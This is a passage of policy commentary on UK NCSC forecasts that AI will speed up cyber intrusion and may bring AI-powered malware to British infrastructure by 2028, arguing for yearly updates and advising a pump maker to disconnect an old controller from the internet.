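In the autumn of 2026, before the forecast's period had ended, the NCSC replaced it with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028 and draws on classified intelligence, industry and academic sources. In its annual review, the agency judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile groups want but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency (NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026)). Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) reports the more specific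 judgement that AI-powered malware is likely to hit British infrastructure by 2028.

This forecast is of a better kind because it names an event and a date. People will be able to check it by the end of 2028, and an electricity company can compare the date with the life of its equipment. The NCSC's announcement, *Cyber chief*, blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment.

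About 18 months separated the last two forecasts. At AISI's February rate, the time horizon would have grown 14-fold in that time. The NCSC publicised the new forecast in early November, AISI got a surprising result when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra the following week, and on 1 December the NCSC wrote of "a major step change". Updating the forecast yearly, with a short note whenever a test result changes one of its judgements, would suit this pace better.

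KBY Technologies reports an NCSC warning that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. The warning also applies to the NCSC's own forecast of May 2025. The pump maker's directors should order the new controller now. It cannot arrive before open-weight models are likely to catch up, so the contractor should disconnect the old controller from the internet without waiting for the new one.
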